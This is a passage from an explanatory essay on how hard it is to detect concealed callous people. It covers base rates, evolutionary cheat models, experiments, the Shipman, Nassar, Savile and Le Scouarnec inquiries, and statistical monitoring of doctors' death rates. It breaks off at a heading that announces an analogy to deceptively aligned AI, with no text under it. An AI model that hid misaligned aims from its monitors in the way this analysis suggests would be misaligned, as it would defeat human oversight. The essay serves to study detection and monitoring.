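Even a sound marker may be a poor guide to an individual. Suppose callous people score half a standard deviation higher than others on some measure, a difference that psychologists usually call medium. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen callous person would score higher than a randomly chosen other person about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

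If both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the callous person's score minus the other person's is 0.5 on average. The standard deviation of this gap is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, because both people's scores vary. The callous person scores higher when the gap is above zero, which is 0.5 / 1.41 = 0.35 standard deviations below the average gap. On a bell curve, 64 percent of cases lie above that point, so guessing that the higher scorer is the callous person would be right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

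The table extends this to larger differences. Its last two columns assume a group of 1,000 people, ten of them callous, and a cutoff that wrongly classifies 20 percent of the others as callous.

| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Random pair ranked correctly | Callous people flagged, of 10 | Share of flagged people who are callous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 4 | 2% |
| 1 | 76% | 6 | 3% |
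| 2 | 92% | 9 | 4% |

A difference of two standard deviations would be extraordinarily large for this field, and even then nearly all of the people flagged would be false positives because the base rate is low.

Combining measures helps only if they make separate mistakes. Four measures that each separate the groups by 0.5 standard deviations, and are otherwise unrelated, together separate them by √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 standard deviation, which raises the 64 percent to 76 percent. Real measures overlap, however. Skin conductance and heart rate both depend on general arousal, so a calm person will look unusual on both, and the second measure adds less than the calculation assumes. *Associations between ANS activity and psychopathic traits* notes that the link between bodily responses and psychopathic traits also changes with the kind of stress, so its researchers randomly assigned people to wait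 for a blast of noise or to give a speech. An assessor who combined several measures would have to know which tasks each one works in, and for whom.

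## Evolutionary models of rare cheats among cooperators

If callous people had a reliable outward sign, others could avoid them, and natural selection might have removed the trait long ago. Neither strangers watching recordings nor researchers using electrodes and scanners have found such a sign. Some evolutionary theorists propose that the reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. In their view, cheating works while cheats are rare, because cooperators then have little reason to look out for them, but stops working once cheats become common.

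Harpending and Sobus made an early case for this in *Sociopathy as an Adaptation* (1987). They also proposed that Briquet's hysteria, a psychiatric term for a pattern of promiscuity, dependency and attention-seeking in women, was the female counterpart to male sociopathy. The psychologist Linda Mealey developed the theory much further in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), arguing that sociopaths are adapted for deceiving others. Most psychologists would now call the people she described psychopathic.

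### Emotions that other people can read

Mealey began with an idea from the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer. Guilt stops people from cheating even when they could get away with it, but it can also benefit them, because others prefer to deal with someone who would feel guilty, provided they can tell who that is. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used the example of blushing. A person known to blush may give away a lie but can gain a great deal wherever trust matters.

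Once people rely on such signs, anyone who can produce them without the feeling can exploit that trust. Mealey described the result as an arms race, in which cooperators get better at noticing deception and cheats get better at hiding it. She expected neither side to win, so a small proportion of cheats would persist.

A cheat also has to predict what other people will do, and Mealey thought sociopaths could do this without sharing anyone's feelings. She cited a 1970 study by Geis and Levy in which people who scored high on a Machiavellianism questionnaire were better than low scorers at guessing how others had answered it. High scorers guessed that everyone was about average and ignored what they had seen of each person. Low scorers could tell who was more Machiavellian than whom, but they greatly underestimated everyone's scores. A cheat may therefore do well enough by knowing what most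 people are like.

### Primary and secondary sociopathy

Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath by their origins. Primary sociopaths inherit a strong predisposition and lack guilt, shame, love and empathy. She expected a small and fairly constant percentage of them in every culture and social class. Secondary sociopaths inherit a weaker predisposition and have normal emotions, but they turn to cheating after growing up with poverty, neglect or failure in competition with their peers. Their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions. The LSRP questionnaire also has primary and secondary scores, but these measure two sets of traits that the same person can have, not Mealey's two kinds of sociopath.

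If Mealey is right, nearly all callous people from comfortable backgrounds are primary sociopaths. She cited a 1987 study by Satterfield that compared the arrests of people at high biological risk of antisocial behavior with those of a control group. The high-risk group were seven times as likely as the controls to have been arrested in the lower class, 25 times as likely in the middle class and 28 times as likely in the upper class. Mealey pointed out that the ratios differed because better-off controls were seldom arrested. For example, if half of the high-risk group were arrested in every class, the ratio would rise from about 7 to 25 when the controls' rate fell from 7 percent to 2 percent. The pattern fits her theory that biology matters more where the environment is good, but a person can be arrested often without being callous.

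Mealey also argued that primary sociopaths lack a conscience because their nervous systems respond weakly to threats, so they do not learn from punishment to feel anxious about doing wrong. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), a commentary on her article, objects that there is no evidence that children acquire morality through punishment. They seem to learn it better by attending to the victims of wrongdoing, often with teachers and other children. If so, weak responses to threat may explain why some people are bold, but not why they don't care about others.

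### The cost of checking a partner

Frank's model shows how cheats could persist without taking over. People pair up for a joint venture in which a cooperator earns 4 with another cooperator and 0 with a cheat. A cooperator can give up 1 to check potential partners first and be sure of choosing another cooperator.

Let *p* be the share of cheats in the population. A cooperator who trusts a random partner earns 4(1 − *p*) on average, and one who checks earns 4 − 1 = 3. The two are equal when

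4(1 − *p*) = 3, so *p* = 1/4.

To see why the share of cheats settles there, suppose that a cheat earns 6 from a trusting cooperator and 2 from another cheat. If no one checks, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat.

| Share of cheats | A trusting cooperator earns | A checking cooperator earns | Cooperators do better to | A cheat earns |
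|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 3 | Trust | 5.6 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3 | Do either | 2 to 5 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3 | Check | 2 |

When 10% of the population cheats, no cooperator checks potential partners, so cheats earn more than cooperators and their share grows. At 40%, every cooperator checks, so cheats can partner only with each other and their share shrinks.

In general, if checking costs *c* and being cheated loses a cooperator *L*, the balance is at

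*p* = *c* / *L*.

If checking cost 0.2 instead of 1, the share of cheats would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. It would reach zero only if checking were free, because otherwise cooperators stop checking when cheats become rare enough, and the remaining cheats prosper. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines cheats born with a letter D on their foreheads, who could deal only with one another and would die out.

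### What the model takes for granted

The formula depends on several assumptions. Cheats out-earn cooperators only when nobody checks them. People pass their way of behaving on to their children, and those who earn more have more children. Partners meet only once, so cheats don't acquire a reputation. Cheats always cheat. The callous surgeon who keeps every rule would therefore count as a cooperator in Frank's model as long as the rules made cheating unprofitable, even though her disposition differs from a cooperator's.

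The model's least realistic assumption is that checking always works. Suppose a check lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.2 but spots only half of the cheats, and a cooperator who spots one can find another partner with no further loss. Checking then saves only about half as much, so cheats have to be about twice as common before it is worthwhile, and their share at balance rises from 5 percent to nearly 11 percent. If the same check lowered the payoff by 1, it would never be worthwhile, however common cheats were, and nothing in the model would stop them from taking over.

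This makes the low prevalence of psychopathy hard to explain. For cheats to make up 1 percent of the population, the burden of a perfect check would have to be a hundredth of the loss from being cheated. The experiments with strangers suggest that checking is much harder than that. Perhaps most cheats are not psychopathic, or something other than checking, such as punishment or gossip, keeps cheats rare.

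People can also decline to deal with anyone. In *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, Beraldo and Sugden analyze a game in which players can stay out and sometimes gain more by cooperating with a cooperator than by cheating one. The option to stay out limits cheating because cheats run short of victims when too many cooperators leave.

Manson and colleagues suggest that the friendly manner of some psychopathic people evolved because it makes them hard to detect, and that the effort of detecting them keeps psychopathic traits in the population. Their finding that trusting viewers misjudged the most psychopathic students fits this idea. But they did not measure whether those students gained anything from being misjudged, or whether they would gain less if there were more of them. Frank's model also leaves out the good partners people would lose by avoiding every stranger they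 suspect, since most of those strangers are not psychopathic.

### Cheats with an honest face

Some biologists doubt that Frank's cooperators could have evolved. They compare his model to a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else with one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would benefit from the others' kindness without returning it, and would spread. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, shows that Frank avoided this problem by assuming a population of honest people who look honest and cheats who look dishonest, with no cheats who look honest.

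Koliofotis nevertheless defends Frank's basic idea. If the same emotion causes both the kind act and the facial expression, a mutation cannot remove the kindness without also changing the expression. He calls this a red beard. It would make social emotions a stable basis for trust, but only to the extent that people cannot produce the expression without the emotion. Most people can fake an eye-crinkling smile, so at least one friendly signal is unreliable. Frank's model leaves out cheats who are callous but have a warm manner.

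Experiments with ordinary people support only part of Frank's argument. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) discuss studies in which people met face to face, could make promises, and then played a prisoner's dilemma. Participants predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favor the selfish. The experiments show that cooperators must recognize each other well enough to make up for what they lose to cheats, not just better than chance. Frank (2005) replied in the same issue.

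### Another way for cheats to stay rare

In a single prisoner's dilemma between random partners, cheats always earn more, so they should spread until nobody cooperates. The psychologist Andrew Colman criticized Mealey's two-person game model on related grounds, calling it inappropriate in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995).

Chicken is a game in which the worst result for both players comes when both are aggressive. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, a cheat earns 3.1 from a cooperator and leaves him with 2, and two cheats earn nothing from each other. If *p* is the proportion of cheats, cheats earn 3.1(1 − *p*) on average and cooperators earn 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 0.05. Cheats stay rare even if nobody can recognize them, because they earn nothing from one another.

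Colman and Wilson published an evolutionary game model of antisocial personality in 1997. They noted that a stable mixture of cooperation and cheating can mean either that a few people are antisocial and the rest are cooperative, or that everyone behaves antisocially some of the time. They favored the first reading because most people are not antisocial. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, prefer the second, in which a minority of psychopathic acts occurs in a generally cooperative population.

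Evidence that psychopathy varies by degree counts against a simple division into two types. Mealey kept the division in part, titling her reply to critics *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not*. A continuous trait could still be subject to frequency-dependent selection, with very callous people doing better when they are rare, but calculations from a two-type model would then be only a rough guide.

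### Prisoner's dilemma experiments

Mealey predicted that sociopaths would do better than average against randomly assigned partners who kept changing, but worse in long games with partners of their own choosing. Some evidence suggests that psychopathic people adjust to their partners. In a 2008 study by Mokros and colleagues, 24 psychopathic male inpatients and 24 men from the general population played against a computer program that retaliated only after two betrayals. The inpatients cheated more and earned more. Gervais and colleagues found in 2013 that people high in primary psychopathic traits tended to cheat partners whose relationship had little value to them. A cheat who kept his valuable partners happy could have a good reputation among them.

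Balbuena and colleagues tested repeated encounters. They gave the LSRP to 448 male Canadian students and recruited 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Pairs sat back to back and played 40 rounds without talking. In each round, each player earned 2.5 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, he earned 5 points and the other earned nothing.

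High scorers were not reliably more likely to defect. In the first round or after a partner cooperated, they defected 42 percent of the time and low scorers 45 percent. After a partner defected, high scorers defected 78 percent of the time and low scorers 68 percent. The odds of defection were about half as high in pairs with one high and one low scorer as in other pairs.

Balbuena and colleagues propose that psychopathic people deter cheating because others learn to expect harsh punishment. The deterrence is uncertain, since there were only 13 mixed pairs. The test that found a difference in retaliation also treated rounds as independent, although one man's 40 choices are closely related. Retaliating required no sacrifice for the common good, because someone who expects his partner to defect again earns 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

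The claim that high scorers earned more is weaker still. A statistical model estimated that they earned 0.54 points more per round than low scorers, after adjusting for both players' behavior, but lost 1.04 points when paired with each other. Actual totals were almost identical, at 73.5 points for high scorers and 74.0 for low scorers. Each point was worth one cent, so the incentive was small, averaging about 74 cents on top of a fixed payment.

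The researchers then put the two groups' defection rates into a computer simulation in which strategies that earned more became more common. The simulation began with 90 percent low scorers, 5 percent high scorers and 5 percent of a third strategy. When the third strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, it drove out the other two in all 50 runs. When the third strategy cheated without provocation 15 percent of the time and failed to retaliate 15 percent of the time, high scorers drove out the other two in all 50 runs.

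Neither result produces a stable minority of cheats. In the version with tit-for-tat, high scorers earned 81 points against low scorers and 75 against other high scorers, while low scorers earned 80 and 74 against the same opponents. High scorers had a one-point advantage in both cases, so their advantage did not depend on being rare. They were also hardly cheats, since they betrayed cooperative partners slightly less often than low scorers did.

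### Adaptation, disorder or by-product

The main rival explanation is that psychopathy is a disorder that natural selection has not removed. Many genes affect personality, and slightly harmful mutations arise in them faster than selection can eliminate them all. On this account, psychopathic people should show other signs of disturbed development. Researchers have looked for one such sign, fluctuating asymmetry, which is small, random differences between the left and right sides of the body. Balbuena and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lalumière, Harris and Rice as evidence that psychopathic people have little fluctuating asymmetry.

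Handedness provides a similar test, because disturbances in early brain development can make people less likely to be right-handed. In 2021 Pullman and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that psychopathic people were about as likely to be right-handed as others. Offenders with more callous and manipulative traits tended to be right-handed more often, and those with more antisocial traits less often. The case for a disorder may therefore be stronger for the impulsive, antisocial traits than for callousness.

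If psychopathy is an evolved cheating strategy, psychopaths should mostly spare their relatives, who share many of their genes, whereas a disorder that weakens normal restraints might put relatives at greater risk. In 2012 Krupp and colleagues found that, among 289 violent offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores tended to have victims less closely related to them. Psychopathic men may have less contact with their families, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out men who had lived with relatives.

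The most direct test would be whether psychopathic people have more surviving children than others. Mealey and Balbuena's team both emphasize deceiving partners and uncommitted sex, which could produce many children with little parental investment. But counting children today would not be enough, because contraception has weakened the link between sex and reproduction, prison separates men from their partners, and an abandoned child may have been much less likely to survive in the past. The theory also requires the advantage to shrink as cheats become more common, so researchers would need to compare populations with different proportions of cheats.

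These tests cannot distinguish an adaptation from a by-product of ordinary variation. Boldness, low concern for strangers and willingness to take risks may each be useful in moderation, and some people will inherit a lot of all three. If the traits were unrelated, one person in 1,000 would be in the top tenth for all three, and more would be if the traits tended to occur together. Such people would be healthy, symmetrical and as often right-handed as anyone else, even if selection had never favored the combination. The by-product account also fits the evidence that psychopathy varies by degree.

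Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic studies. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well. Mealey relied heavily on evidence of partial inheritance, but a partly inherited trait could be an adaptation, a result of harmful mutations, or a by-product.

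### Impulsive people make poor cheats

A cheat who lives by deception needs patience. He has to build trust before he abuses it, keep his stories consistent and leave before his victims talk to each other. Cleckley's patients did none of this, and took great risks for tiny rewards. Mealey reported that sociopaths do poorly when rewards are delayed and respond more to immediate penalties than to threats of later punishment. She used this to argue for quick, predictable punishment, but it also suggests that many sociopaths would be bad at the strategy she thought they had evolved to follow.

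Mealey's theory can partly accommodate impulsiveness, because selection can favor traits that increase reproduction even when they shorten or disrupt a person's life. A man who seduces several women and moves on might leave many descendants even if he ends up poor, jailed or dead at 40. This explanation works better for sexual deception than for fraud or false friendship, where a cheat gains most by staying trusted for years.

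Callous people with good self-control would be much better at lasting deception than those without it. But meanness and disinhibition tend to occur together, so most very callous people have below-average self-control. If selection had shaped callousness mainly for concealed cheating, one would expect them to have above-average self-control.

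## Inquiries into respected people who harmed others for years

If most very callous people lack the self-control for lasting deception, respected people who harm others for decades should be rare. Some do exist, and judges, police inspectors and government investigators have reviewed the entire careers of some of them. Four well-documented cases are the British family doctor Harold Shipman, the American gymnastics doctor Larry Nassar, the British broadcaster Jimmy Savile and the French surgeon Joël Le Scouarnec. The investigators wanted to establish what these men did and who knew about it, not to measure their personalities, so the cases are good evidence of how harm can continue behind a good reputation but only indirect evidence about psychopathy.

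### Harold Shipman

Shipman practiced in Hyde, near Manchester, where many patients considered him "the best doctor in Hyde". In the Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002), the judge Janet Smith concluded that he had killed 215 patients, usually with an injection of diamorphine (medical heroin). Most were elderly women living alone. Smith also found real grounds for suspicion in 45 other deaths. She later examined his years as a junior hospital doctor and raised her estimate to about 250 patients between 1971 and 1998, according to The Irish Times' *Shipman killed 15 as a student doctor*.

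His record already contained a serious warning. In 1975 his partners at an earlier practice discovered that he was dishonestly obtaining pethidine, an opioid, for his own use. He pleaded guilty to eight offences, including forging a prescription, and asked the court to take 74 similar offences into account. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, took no disciplinary action, and the Home Office did not restrict his use of controlled drugs. He promised never to carry such drugs again, so he did not have to keep a register of them. In 1996 he obtained enough diamorphine in a dying patient's name to kill about 360 people.

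The official checks on deaths relied on Shipman's word. He certified the cause of death for all but three of the 215 victims. Most of the bodies were cremated, which required a second doctor to confirm the cause and a third to check the forms. He avoided the coroner, who investigates unexplained deaths, by claiming to know why the patient had died and persuading relatives that a post-mortem was unnecessary.

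### The warning of March 1998

The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) describes how Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice across the street, told the coroner on 24 March 1998 that Shipman might be killing his patients. In three months, Reynolds and her partners had countersigned cremation forms for 16 of his patients, while their own practice, with about three times as many patients, had lost only 14. Shipman's death rate was therefore more than three times theirs, even without counting his patients who were buried or died in hospital. An undertaker had also noticed that the patients of his who died were often elderly women found at home, fully dressed and apparently not ill.

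Reynolds told the coroner that Shipman might be a devoted doctor who cared for old people at home and visited them often, or he might be a murderer. Either would explain the visits and the deaths at home, but devotion would not easily explain so many deaths.

The detective inspector who took the case did not understand the comparison of death rates. He did not check the national police computer, which would have shown the drug convictions. He also failed to tell the coroner that two bodies were still available for examination, and Smith thought that tests on either would probably have found morphine.

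The inspector relied instead on Alan Banks, a medical adviser to the local health authority, who knew and respected Shipman. Banks examined the records of 14 dead patients. Thirteen were women, 12 had died at home, and Shipman had been present around the time of 10 of the deaths. Banks thought that a few of the deaths should have gone to the coroner, but he reassured the inspector. Smith concluded that Banks had expected to find nothing wrong and could not open his mind to the possibility that Shipman had harmed anyone.

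The undertaker's father, Alan Massey, went to see Shipman on 2 April and told him people were talking. Shipman was relaxed and offered to let anyone concerned inspect his book of death certificates. Massey left entirely reassured. The police closed the investigation on 17 April, and Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest in September.

Smith believed that Massey's visit made Shipman stop killing for a time. He had killed 15 patients in the first three months of the year, then none for about seven weeks. If she was right, he responded to the risk of being caught, as one would expect of someone knowingly hiding his crimes.

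But his downfall fits that account badly. He forged the will of his last victim, Kathleen Grundy, to make himself the sole heir, and her daughter went to the police. Grundy's body contained morphine. Dyer's *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds* reports that Smith called the will a "crude forgery" that made detection inevitable and suggested that Shipman needed to draw attention to his crimes. Her suggestion is speculation, and Ward's *Shipman's motive may have been 'addiction to killing'* quotes her admission that she could shed "very little light" on why he killed.

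### Larry Nassar

Nassar treated gymnasts at Michigan State University and was the doctor of the US women's national team for many years. Parents and athletes valued his friendly manner and his connection with the Olympics. He sexually abused patients from the 1990s until 2016, presenting the abuse as treatment.

Larissa Boyce, then a teenage gymnast, says she told a university coach in 1997 that Larry Nassar had abused her. The coach denied being told. A jury convicted the coach in 2020 of lying to police about the conversation, but an appeals court overturned the verdict the following year. The next warning, in 2004, is undisputed. A 17-year-old patient went to the police in Meridian Township, Michigan. Nassar told officers that she had misunderstood a recognized medical technique and gave them a slide presentation about it. They closed the case without consulting an independent doctor.

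The university investigated another patient's complaint in 2014 and cleared him after consulting medical specialists who worked there and knew him. It let him return under new precautions, which his dean failed to enforce. A jury later convicted the dean of neglect of duty.

In 2015 USA Gymnastics, the sport's governing body, learned of complaints by elite gymnasts about Larry Nassar, its national team doctor, and reported him to the FBI after about five weeks. A 2021 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents in Indianapolis interviewed one athlete by telephone, did not alert the authorities in Michigan and stopped pursuing the case. Meanwhile, the head of that office had talked to the president of USA Gymnastics about a possible job with the US Olympic Committee. Nassar went on seeing patients at Michigan State University for another year. Rachael Denhollander,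 a former patient, exposed him in September 2016 by describing the abuse in the *Indianapolis Star*. More than 150 women and girls later gave statements in court.

### Jimmy Savile

Savile presented popular BBC programs, raised millions of pounds for hospitals and received a knighthood in 1990. He died in 2011 without being charged. In *Giving Victims a Voice* (2013), the Metropolitan Police and the children's charity NSPCC recorded 214 sexual offences dating from 1955 to 2009.

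In *Mistakes Were Made* (2013), Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary reviewed what the police had known about Jimmy Savile. The earliest warning came from a man in Cheshire, who said he had reported Savile to a local officer in 1963 and that the officer had told him to forget about it. Several police forces later received other allegations but did not connect them.

Surrey Police interviewed Savile in 2009 in his office at Stoke Mandeville Hospital, where he was a celebrated fundraiser. He denied everything and said he was ready to sue. Prosecutors dropped the case because the women who had accused him would not support a trial. Alison Levitt, a lawyer who reviewed that decision for the Director of Public Prosecutions, found that nobody had told the women about one another. She thought a prosecution might have been possible if the police and prosecutors had handled the case differently.

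Smith, who had led the Shipman Inquiry, also investigated Savile's conduct at the BBC. Her 2016 report identified 72 victims connected with his work there. Some staff had heard complaints or rumors but did not pass them to senior managers, partly because the BBC treated its stars as too valuable to challenge. An ITV documentary exposed him in October 2012. The BBC's *Newsnight* had dropped its own investigation in December 2011, shortly before the BBC broadcast tributes to him. The Pollard Review, which the BBC commissioned, concluded that the editor's decision, which looks like self-protection, was flawed but made in good faith.

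Savile did some of the concealing himself. In a 2000 documentary, he told the journalist Louis Theroux that he claimed to dislike children because it put the tabloids off. This was impression management, although he was willing to describe it on television.

### Joël Le Scouarnec

Le Scouarnec was a digestive surgeon at several hospitals in western France, and colleagues thought him competent and polite. In May 2025 a court in Vannes convicted him of raping or sexually assaulting 299 patients, most of them children, between 1989 and 2014, and gave him the maximum sentence of 20 years. He was already serving 15 years for crimes against four other children.

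The first warning came from the FBI, which told the French authorities in 2004 that he had used websites containing images of child abuse. A court gave him a four-month suspended sentence in 2005 but did not stop him from practicing or treating children.

Other people who could have acted then learned of Le Scouarnec's conviction. In 2006 Thierry Bonvalot, a psychiatrist at the hospital in Quimperlé, found out and warned its management. The local council of the doctors' professional body also heard, and nearly all its members voted that Le Scouarnec had not broken the code of ethics. He kept his post. When the hospital's surgical unit closed, he moved to a hospital in Jonzac, whose director hired him although he had told her about the conviction. In 2017 a six-year-old neighbor told her parents about him. The police searched his house and found written records of his crimes. Many of his former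 patients first learned from these records that they were victims.

### Testing the idea of a perfect mask

The record includes complaints made before anything outside the person's control went wrong, so a good manner was not enough to conceal the person completely.

| | Shipman | Nassar | Savile | Le Scouarnec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | "Best doctor in Hyde" | Trusted doctor to Olympic gymnasts | Television star and charity fundraiser | Competent, polite surgeon |
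| Known span | 1971–1998 | 1990s–2016 | 1955–2009 | 1989–2014, and a further case in 2017 |
| First warning | Drug convictions, 1976; suspected killing, March 1998 | Complaint in 1997 (disputed); police report, 2004 | Complaint in 1963 | FBI tip, 2004 |
| Who received it | Medical council; later the coroner and police | University coach; township police | Local police officer | French authorities; later hospital managers |
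| Why it failed | Trust in him; a poor investigation | Police accepted his medical explanation | Officer dismissed it; forces did not connect later reports | Light sentence, no ban; managers kept or hired him |
| What exposed him | Forged will, 1998 | Former patient in a newspaper, 2016 | Documentary after his death, 2012 | A child's report, 2017 |
| Delay | 22 years from the convictions, about 4 months from the warning of killing | 19 or 12 years | 49 years | 13 years |

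In the Nassar and Savile cases, victims recognized the harm and reported it, so the men mainly deceived the people who heard the complaints. Le Scouarnec had to conceal even less after 2005, because the people who let him keep working knew about his conviction and apparently did not think it made him dangerous to patients.

Shipman came closest to complete concealment. His patients, who knew him best at work, mostly trusted him to the end. An undertaker and the doctors across the street, who saw little of his bedside manner but knew how many of his patients died, suspected him. Even he made some unfavorable impressions. The Inquiry's chapter on his character has sections on dishonesty and on "aggression, conceit and contempt", and the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll* describes a man whom patients adored but who had few friends.

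These cases probably make warnings look less effective than they are. If a hospital acts on the first complaint about a surgeon, he never becomes notorious and there is no long inquiry into his career. The four men are also known only because somebody exposed them, so anyone who concealed similar crimes completely is missing. For both reasons, the cases cannot show how common such people are.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. Readers of the 2004 police report already know that Nassar was guilty, but the officers had only one patient's account and a doctor's confident explanation. They may have heard other complaints about doctors that were misunderstandings. Smith's Second Report opens with a passage on the dangers of hindsight. She still found that the police investigating Shipman had missed ordinary steps, such as looking up his criminal record.

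### How standing and institutions helped to conceal

A good reputation changes how people interpret evidence. Banks was right to think murder unlikely even after a colleague's warning, because so few doctors are murderers. But he treated the low odds as a reason to look less carefully. A test for morphine would have settled the matter however unlikely murder had seemed, and testing would have been a small burden compared with another death.

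Expert status had a similar effect. When Nassar said that he had performed a legitimate treatment, the Meridian Township officers could not judge the claim themselves, and Nassar, the suspect, seemed best qualified to explain it. An outside specialist could have judged it without knowing whether Nassar was kind. The university consulted specialists in 2014, but it chose his colleagues.

Some of the concealment came from people protecting other interests. Small French hospitals had trouble recruiting surgeons, USA Gymnastics wanted to protect its reputation and Olympic program, and hospitals benefited from Savile's fundraising. These interests could influence people who did not approve of the crimes or even believe they had happened. A manager with no replacement for a surgeon will be inclined to accept the mildest interpretation of his criminal conviction.

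Complaints were also spread across several institutions. An office that receives one complaint can dismiss it as a misunderstanding more easily than an office that receives ten about the same man. Complaints about Savile were divided in this way in 2009, as were those that patients made about Nassar to the police, the university and his sport's governing body. This helped both men, whether or not they had planned it.

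Years of undetected harm are therefore poor evidence of exceptional acting skill. If a different police officer had investigated Shipman in March 1998, his manner would have been just as convincing, but his last three victims would probably have lived.

### Charting a doctor's deaths

After the trial, Richard Baker, a professor at the University of Leicester, compared the deaths that Shipman had certified with those certified by similar local doctors. He estimated an excess of 236 deaths at home or in the surgery, with a plausible range of 198 to 277. The Shipman Inquiry, which examined the deaths one by one, came to nearly the same total. Cremation forms also showed that Shipman had reported being present at 19.5 percent of the deaths, compared with 0.8 percent for the other doctors, and that 55 percent of his patients' deaths had occurred between 1 p.m. and 7 p.m., compared with 25 percent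 of theirs.

Statisticians then asked whether routine monitoring would have caught him. They used a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. In a common version, a statistician works out how far a doctor's deaths in a year exceed the expected number and divides by the standard deviation of the yearly figures. Call the result *z*. The chart keeps a running total:

new total = old total + *z* − *a*

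The allowance *a* is usually half the increase that the chart is meant to detect. It makes the total drift down in normal years, and if the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

A team at Imperial College London tested charts of this kind for the Inquiry. According to Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, Shipman had about 10 excess deaths a year in the early 1990s (*z* = 1.7) and nearly 40 in 1998 (*z* = 6.6), so one standard deviation was about six deaths. The table applies these figures to a chart with an allowance of 1 and an alarm threshold of 3, ignoring chance variation.

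| Excess deaths a year | *z* | Added to the total each year | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Nothing, since the total returns to zero | Never |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 5 years |
| 40 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 1 year |

In this example, a doctor who killed three patients a year would never be detected, and one who killed ten a year would kill about 50 before the alarm went off.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a version of the chart would in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. All 143 killings at his last surgery came after that date. But *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) found that the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the figures and the doctors used for comparison. By the end of 1997 he had killed 197 of the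 215. In practice nobody could have drawn the chart in 1985, because no one collected death rates for individual family doctors. The Imperial team could find suitable data only from 1993 onward.

### Innocent doctors with high death rates

The Imperial team applied its charts to 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. If the same proportion held for the 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales, about 290 others would have come under suspicion over the seven years. This figure is rough because the pilot covered only five areas.

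That setting was designed to detect only very large increases. Thomas describes the target as a death rate four times higher than expected, but Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, describe it as four standard deviations above the usual average. Their description makes more sense because the expected value on the chart's scale is zero. A chart set to detect smaller increases would probably have caught Shipman sooner and flagged more of his colleagues.

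Billett and her colleagues investigated five of the 11 other doctors, all in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates, adjusted for age and sex, were 45 to 139 percent above the county average. One doctor had 50 patients die in a year when about 21 deaths were expected, an excess just short of the 30 people Shipman killed in 1995.

The most likely explanation was that these doctors had many patients in nursing homes. The five doctors' patient death rates correlated strongly with the share of their patients who died in such homes (*r* = 0.95), although a correlation based on five people is weak evidence by itself. Two experienced doctors also read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no sign of poor care. In 114 cases, at least one of them would have certified the death as the original doctor had. In the other 39, both were unsure, mostly because the notes contained too little information.

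The researchers acknowledge that their investigation has limits. The reviewers knew why they were reading the notes and which doctors were involved, and the study covered only one year for each doctor. Thin notes are also a weak basis for clearing doctors, who could keep them thin on purpose to hide something. Having many nursing-home patients does not establish that a doctor gave them good care. Even so, investigating five doctors took a great deal of time and money, and a national system would have had to repeat the work for hundreds.

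Baker's estimate of excess deaths among Shipman's patients rose from 236 to 297 when he included deaths in nursing and residential homes, but the Inquiry found that Shipman had killed only three patients in such places. Most of the additional deaths probably had innocent causes. Monitoring only deaths at home would prevent many false alarms, but a killer who knew this could avoid detection by killing patients elsewhere.

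Spiegelhalter and Best recommended using the charts as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation after each alarm. They also noted proposals to register patients with whole practices instead of individual doctors, which would hide one doctor's excess deaths among the patients of several others. English hospitals have such a system. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes monthly alerts that Imperial College has issued since 2007 for particular diagnoses and procedures. The alerts helped reveal serious failings at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, but they identify a hospital, not a person.

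The other approach is to check each death. Since September 2024, an independent doctor called a medical examiner has had to review the records of every death in England and Wales that does not go to a coroner. The examiner offers the family a chance to raise concerns, so a doctor like Shipman could no longer avoid scrutiny just by reassuring relatives. The two additional doctors who signed cremation forms in Shipman's time were also supposed to be a safeguard. The new check will work better only if examiners are more willing than Banks was to believe that a respected colleague might have killed someone.

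## Whether concealed psychopathy is a sound analogy for deceptively aligned AI

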